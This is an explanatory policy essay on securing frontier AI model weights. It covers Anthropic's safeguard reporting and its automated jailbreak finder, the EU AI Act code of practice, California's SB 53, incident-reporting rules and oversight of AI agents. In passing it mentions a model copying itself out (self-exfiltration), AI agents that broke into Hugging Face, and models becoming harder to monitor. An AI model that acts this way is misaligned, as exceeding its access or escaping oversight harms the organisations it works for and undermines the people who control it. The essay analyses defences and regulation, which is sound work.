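Anthropic now publishes more evidence about its safeguards than before. It has promised a risk report every three to six months that covers its safeguards and their effectiveness. If its practices later differ from the report, it must record and report noteworthy changes. The published version may omit sensitive details, but Anthropic must disclose each omission, and at least 200 employees see the full text. Employees can report suspected violations anonymously, and Anthropic has promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns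 publicly.

Outside review is more limited. Anthropic must obtain a full external review only if a report covers a highly capable model and omits information that a reasonable researcher would consider important. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review in other cases and must approve the reviewers. The reviewers see nearly everything and publish their disagreements, but the policy does not require Anthropic to follow their advice. A separate review, about once a year, checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, and it could do so without examining whether the weights can be stolen.

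One goal in Anthropic's roadmap was to build an automated system that finds jailbreaks at least as well as participants in its bug bounty programme, which rewards people for reporting them. The company reported that the system matched or beat the best human submission in all 24 comparisons. These are Anthropic's own results, but the goal is worded specifically enough that another laboratory could repeat this kind of test.

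A goal on isolated networks is harder to grade. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) says the company planned to simulate its main work under extreme security, including physical controls. In May 2026 it moved the deadline for the first phase from 15 May to 30 September and said it doubted isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. In October it said it had "broadly achieved the substantive components", although it had not focused on the physical controls. It had built prototype environments to measure the loss of productivity, listed the controls it would need and begun to introduce them. It also planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. This is progress, but a stricter grader could have marked the goal as partly met.

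In a related project, Anthropic built a prototype that checks whether outputs come from a particular set of weights. It resembles the checks for stolen weights hidden in a model's answers, but its main purpose is to reveal whether an attacker has altered or replaced the model. While building it, Anthropic began signing all the text that its models send and receive internally. The signatures have so far caught one harmless fault, which shows that the check can detect a discrepancy in real traffic, but not how it would perform against an attacker trying to avoid it.

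Anthropic's main remaining security goal is to complete "a strong majority" of a list of improvements by 1 July 2027. In October the company added the physical security of data centres to this goal because it is building more of its own. Running its own buildings would reduce its dependence on cloud providers' staff, but Anthropic would have to provide the guards, locks and vetting itself. The public roadmap leaves out some details to avoid helping attackers, which also makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether the company has completed the most important items.

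Anthropic has committed to embedding independent evaluators in the company and giving them deeper access to its models and internal information than outside reviewers usually have. These evaluators could examine material that the company cannot publish. Anthropic also set a deadline of 15 December 2026 to propose how governments could support such evaluators, including who should pay them and how to protect their independence. Whether their findings are more trustworthy than the company's own will depend largely on those details, because an evaluator whom the company pays and can dismiss has a reason to be lenient.

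## What governments require

Developers cannot revise legal requirements as they can their own policies. According to the second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), most AI risk management was still voluntary in early 2026, though a few jurisdictions were making parts of it legally required. Of the rules in force, the European Union's cover access to model weights in the most detail.

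### The European duty to secure weights

The EU's AI Act applies to companies that offer general-purpose AI models on the European market. Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. Providers must ensure adequate cybersecurity for these models and the buildings and machines that hold them. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

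The word "adequate" is vague, so a code of practice fills in the details. Companies that sign the code can demonstrate compliance by following it, and others must demonstrate it another way. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta and the three Chinese companies that Anthropic accused of copying Claude are not on the list, but the Act still binds them if they offer covered models in the EU.

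Each signatory must define a Security Goal that "specifies the threat actors that their security mitigations are intended to protect against" (*Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the code). The goal must cover criminals and other non-state outsiders with the capability of about ten experienced professionals working for several months with €1 million, which is close to RAND's OC3. It must also cover insiders and any other attackers the company expects, so a company has to plan for state attackers only if it expects them.

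The code defines insider threats as "hostile operations by humans, AI models, and/or AI systems" with access to sensitive resources, and it also covers accidental leaks. Its examples include senior managers, disgruntled employees and a model that copies itself out. Anthropic signed the code, so its Security Goal should cover threats from the employees its ASL-3 standard leaves out. Outsiders may not be able to check this, because the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, receives the full report on each model while the public gets at most a summary.

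The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) lists the expected controls in an appendix.

| Subject | What the code asks for | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Copies | A secure register of every device and location that stores the weights | How many copies there may be |
| Permissions | Explicit authorisation of each person and program, checked at least every six months | How many people, and whether two must approve |
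| Interfaces | A security review of all software with access to the weights, and hardening such as output limits | How much data may leave |
| Stored weights | 256-bit encryption, with the keys in a security chip | Who controls the keys |
| Weights in use | Confidential computing with attestation, "as appropriate" | When it is appropriate |
| Insiders | Background checks, training, integrity tests of staff, sandboxes around models | How to limit what executives can approve |
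| Outside checks | Independent security reviews "if internal expertise is inadequate" | Who decides that it is inadequate |

The appendix never mentions multi-party approval. It does ask for "restrictions on device and account sharing", but this clause seems to be meant for employees' accounts, so it may not cover the single credential that many research workloads shared at OpenAI, a signatory. A company may replace any listed control with another that achieves the same objective, provided it justifies the change to the AI Office.

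A model is exempt from the security commitment if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. Otherwise, the commitment lasts until the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them, even if the developer sells access to the model through an interface.

### The Commission's first questions

The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information and evaluate a model itself. In extreme cases it can restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reports that poor security can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €40 billion could therefore be fined up to €1.2 billion.

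The Commission sent its first requests for information within a month, probably on 24 August. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers that deal with the AI Office, gives that date in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, which is less likely because it was a Saturday. Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen said in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* that about ten companies with the most advanced models received questions on safety. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic and firms from China. The questions covered protection against physical, human and AI-related risks, as well as outside evaluation and the monitoring of models in use.

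*EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) cites a Euronews report that the AI Office wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic because it found the documents they had volunteered about their agents' intrusions insufficient. In November the Commission asked both companies for more information. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

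These questions are not findings that anyone broke the law. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies to these incidents. One difficulty is that the Act regulates models on the European market, whereas most of the agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on an unreleased research model. The code covers development before release, but it is voluntary.

### California's duty to publish a plan

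California's SB 53, signed on 29 September 2025, was the first US state law aimed specifically at frontier AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Large developers must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). They must update the framework at least once a year.

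The phrase "internal or external" means a developer must include employees in the description. But the law sets no minimum level of protection, so a developer that published a weak plan and followed it would comply. Unlike a purely voluntary policy, the law lets California penalise a company for breaking its published plan, although the maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is small compared with the cost of training a frontier model.

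### Who would learn of a theft

Suppose a thief copies the weights of a private model, the developer finds out a month later, and nobody has yet been hurt. Whether the authorities learn of the theft depends on which rule applies.

| Rule | Whom it binds | Would it reveal this theft? |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Companies that chose to sign | Yes, to the AI Office, within five days of discovery |
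| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | Not through the clause on weights, which requires death or injury |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers, from 1 January 2027 | Probably not, if nobody is hurt |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Frontier developers, with audits from 2028 | An auditor might find the weakness |
| White House accord | Nobody, legally | Only if an auditor finds it and the company discloses it |

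The code's five-day deadline applies to serious cybersecurity breaches, "including the (self-)exfiltration of model weights and cyberattacks". Signatories must then send an update every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The clause also fits an intrusion by an agent. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack on 20 July, so under the code its first report would have been due by 25 July. The deadline runs from the day the company becomes aware of the incident, so it does not address the earlier weeks in which OpenAI missed the warning signs.

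California's definition of a critical safety incident includes unauthorized access to weights or their exfiltration "that results in death, bodily injury", according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). This condition is badly suited to weights because the harm from a stolen model may come years after the theft, while the authorities could do most to limit it in the first days. New York brought its act close to California's during final negotiations, so the act probably has the same condition, though its reporting deadline is 72 hours rather than 15 days.

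All these reporting duties depend on the developer noticing the theft, which may never happen, so audits could reveal more than incident reports. An auditor can discover that, say, 300 people are able to copy the weights, whether or not anyone has. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required annual outside audits from 2030, to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, the auditors would have checked whether developers complied with their own safety protocols. That would show whether a company followed its protocols, but not whether they were strong enough to stop a thief. The enacted law has no such audits, so the Illinois requirement is more interesting to watch.

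On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. The accord provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). No one can enforce it in court. Its auditors could still be useful if they test access to the weights and someone outside the company reads their results.

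### Sending weights abroad

Export rules cover transfers that a developer makes willingly, such as copying a model to a foreign data centre. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which for the first time required licences to export model weights. The requirement covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, except those whose weights were public. In May 2025, two days before most of the framework's requirements were due to apply, the department announced it was withdrawing the rule.

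The withdrawal left weights under the general export rules, which restrict dealings with sanctioned parties and support for foreign weapons programmes or military intelligence but do not require a licence merely because a file contains a frontier model. A developer that wants to run its model in a friendly country therefore mostly decides for itself whether the site is secure enough.

The abandoned rule would have done little against theft, because it relied on people applying for licences, which thieves would not do. It would have helped control access by requiring developers to tell the government where they planned to send a full copy of a model's weights, and the government could have refused or set conditions. It would not have affected foreign customers who use a model through an interface, because the weights stay where they are.

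### Rules for agents

No government has yet made a general rule about which credentials an agent may hold or which of its actions need approval. The EU code covers models, not the systems built from them. It mentions ways of identifying models and monitoring incidents among agents, but only as examples of possible safety measures. From December 2027, the AI Act will require that people be able to oversee and stop systems in "high-risk" uses such as hiring. These duties depend on what a system is used for, so an agent with power to delete a company's databases may fall outside them.

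Most official work on agents is guidance that companies are not obliged to follow. In February 2026 NIST published a concept paper on identity and authorization for software and AI agents, in which it asked how organisations could apply existing standards such as OAuth. NIST also consulted on agent security in general. According to FedScoop, its analysis in May found broad agreement that agents create new kinds of threat, and that worries about security are slowing adoption.

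The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is voluntary too. It names prompt injection as one of the risks that distinguish AI from other software, and the government intends the code to become the basis of an international standard. In December 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that prompt injection may never be completely fixed and advised developers to limit what a system can do if an attack succeeds. This guidance supports the argument for narrow credentials, but it is not binding.

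US federal agencies are under firmer rules. They have to apply NIST's catalogue of security controls, which extends least privilege to processes acting on behalf of users. An agency that gives an agent an employee's full access is arguably breaking an existing rule, even though its drafters were not thinking of language models. Rudolf Rojas of the Department of Agriculture said at the October conference that MeriTalk covered, "I would not want to give an agent my privileges or roles".

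In April 2025, the White House budget office told federal agencies to provide human oversight of "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions affecting people's rights or safety. This would cover an agent that decides benefit claims but might not cover one that maintains the claims database.

Gleb Tsipursky, the consultant who proposed sorting government AI systems into three levels, wants purchasing rules to fill the gap. Every agent an agency buys would come with an "authority statement" listing its credentials, the networks and data it can reach, whether it can run code or contact outsiders, and what it may do without approval. Officials would have to approve any increase in that authority. This is one person's proposal, but it would be cheap, and it would give auditors a definite list to compare with the agent's actual permissions.

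### The case for a stronger state role

Economists would recognise the main argument for binding minimum levels. A developer that loses its weights bears only part of the damage. Let C be the yearly cost of a control, Δp the amount by which it reduces the chance of theft, L the developer's own loss from a theft, and H the harm to everyone else. A developer looking only to its own finances buys the control if

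Δp × L > C,

while the public gains from it if

Δp × (L + H) > C.

In an invented example, a control costs €200 million and cuts the chance of theft from 3 to 1 percent. If a theft would cost the developer €5 billion, the control saves it an expected €100 million, so the developer declines to adopt it. If others would lose another €50 billion, the total expected saving is €1.1 billion, more than five times the control's cost. Some developers do spend more than self-interest requires. A legal minimum would also address Anthropic's worry about competitors with weaker protections.

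A minimum requirement is only as effective as the checks on it. In an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, two members of the European Parliament and other signatories complain that the most demanding duties in the AI Act rest on companies' own declarations, and ask the EU to build the capacity to verify them. The Commission says it is preparing secure environments in which to test the most advanced models itself. Testing what a model can do does not show whether someone can steal it, however. To test that, a government would have to send skilled attackers against a company's real systems. Governments are well placed to do so because their intelligence agencies know how the strongest attackers work.

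Skilled staff may be the hardest requirement for governments to meet. The experts who chaired the drafting of the EU code recommended 100 people for the Commission's AI safety unit and 200 for enforcing the Act as a whole, with far higher pay than usual. Without such staff, a government could test and certify a system that a competent thief would get through.

The most ambitious proposal would make a government official one of the approvers. A company's leaders would find it harder to overrule an official than an employee. The arrangement could work only for rare and serious requests, such as copying the full weights to a new site or removing a model's safeguards for secret use.

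Whether the official makes theft harder depends on how the rule combines the approvals. Suppose that an attacker has a 2 percent chance of corrupting the company's own approval process and a 5 percent chance of corrupting the official, independently. If both must agree, the attacker's chance is

0.02 × 0.05 = 0.1 percent.

If either can release the weights, it is

1 − 0.98 × 0.95 = 6.9 percent.

Adding an official to the release decision makes the weights safer if the official can veto a release, but less safe if the official can order one.

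### Abuse, cost and published weights

A government could abuse its veto by holding up a company it dislikes or demanding favours for its consent. The official holding the veto may also work for the same government that wants to use the model for surveillance or war, and could join the company's leaders in hiding that use instead of preventing it. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, argues that safeguards must cover risky uses of advanced models behind closed doors as well as public releases. *California SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025) does not help here, because its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government. A veto would be safer if the official had to give reasons within a fixed time, a court could overrule a refusal, and a legislative committee saw the log of what both sides had approved.

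Testing and minimum levels involve less discretion, so they are less open to this kind of abuse. But test results create a new danger, because a government file listing every laboratory's weaknesses would be extremely valuable to a spy.

Security also has large fixed costs. If meeting a required level cost €30 million a year, a developer with revenue of €30 billion would spend 0.1 percent of it, while one with €100 million would spend 30 percent. The EU code lets small companies submit less detailed reports but does not generally lower their security requirements, and a small company's dangerous model is no less attractive to thieves. The better way to spare small developers is to tie the duty to what a model can do. The training threshold of 10²⁵ calculations does this poorly. The code's chairs warned that hundreds of models may soon exceed it, although they wrote the chapter for only about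 5 to 15 companies.

Published weights raise the most awkward objection to a minimum security level, because they can make it pointless. Under the EU's exemption, once a developer anywhere publishes a strong model, the security duty ends for every weaker model. This is reasonable, but it means that a government requiring strict protection for models of a given capability benefits only until somebody publishes an equally capable one. To keep the benefit, the government would also have to restrict publication, which many technology companies oppose. Supporters of a minimum can answer that even a delay has value, because it gives defenders time to fix the flaws that a stronger model can find. Its value depends on how far the best published models lag behind the best private ones, and the lag has to be long enough for defenders to make those fixes.
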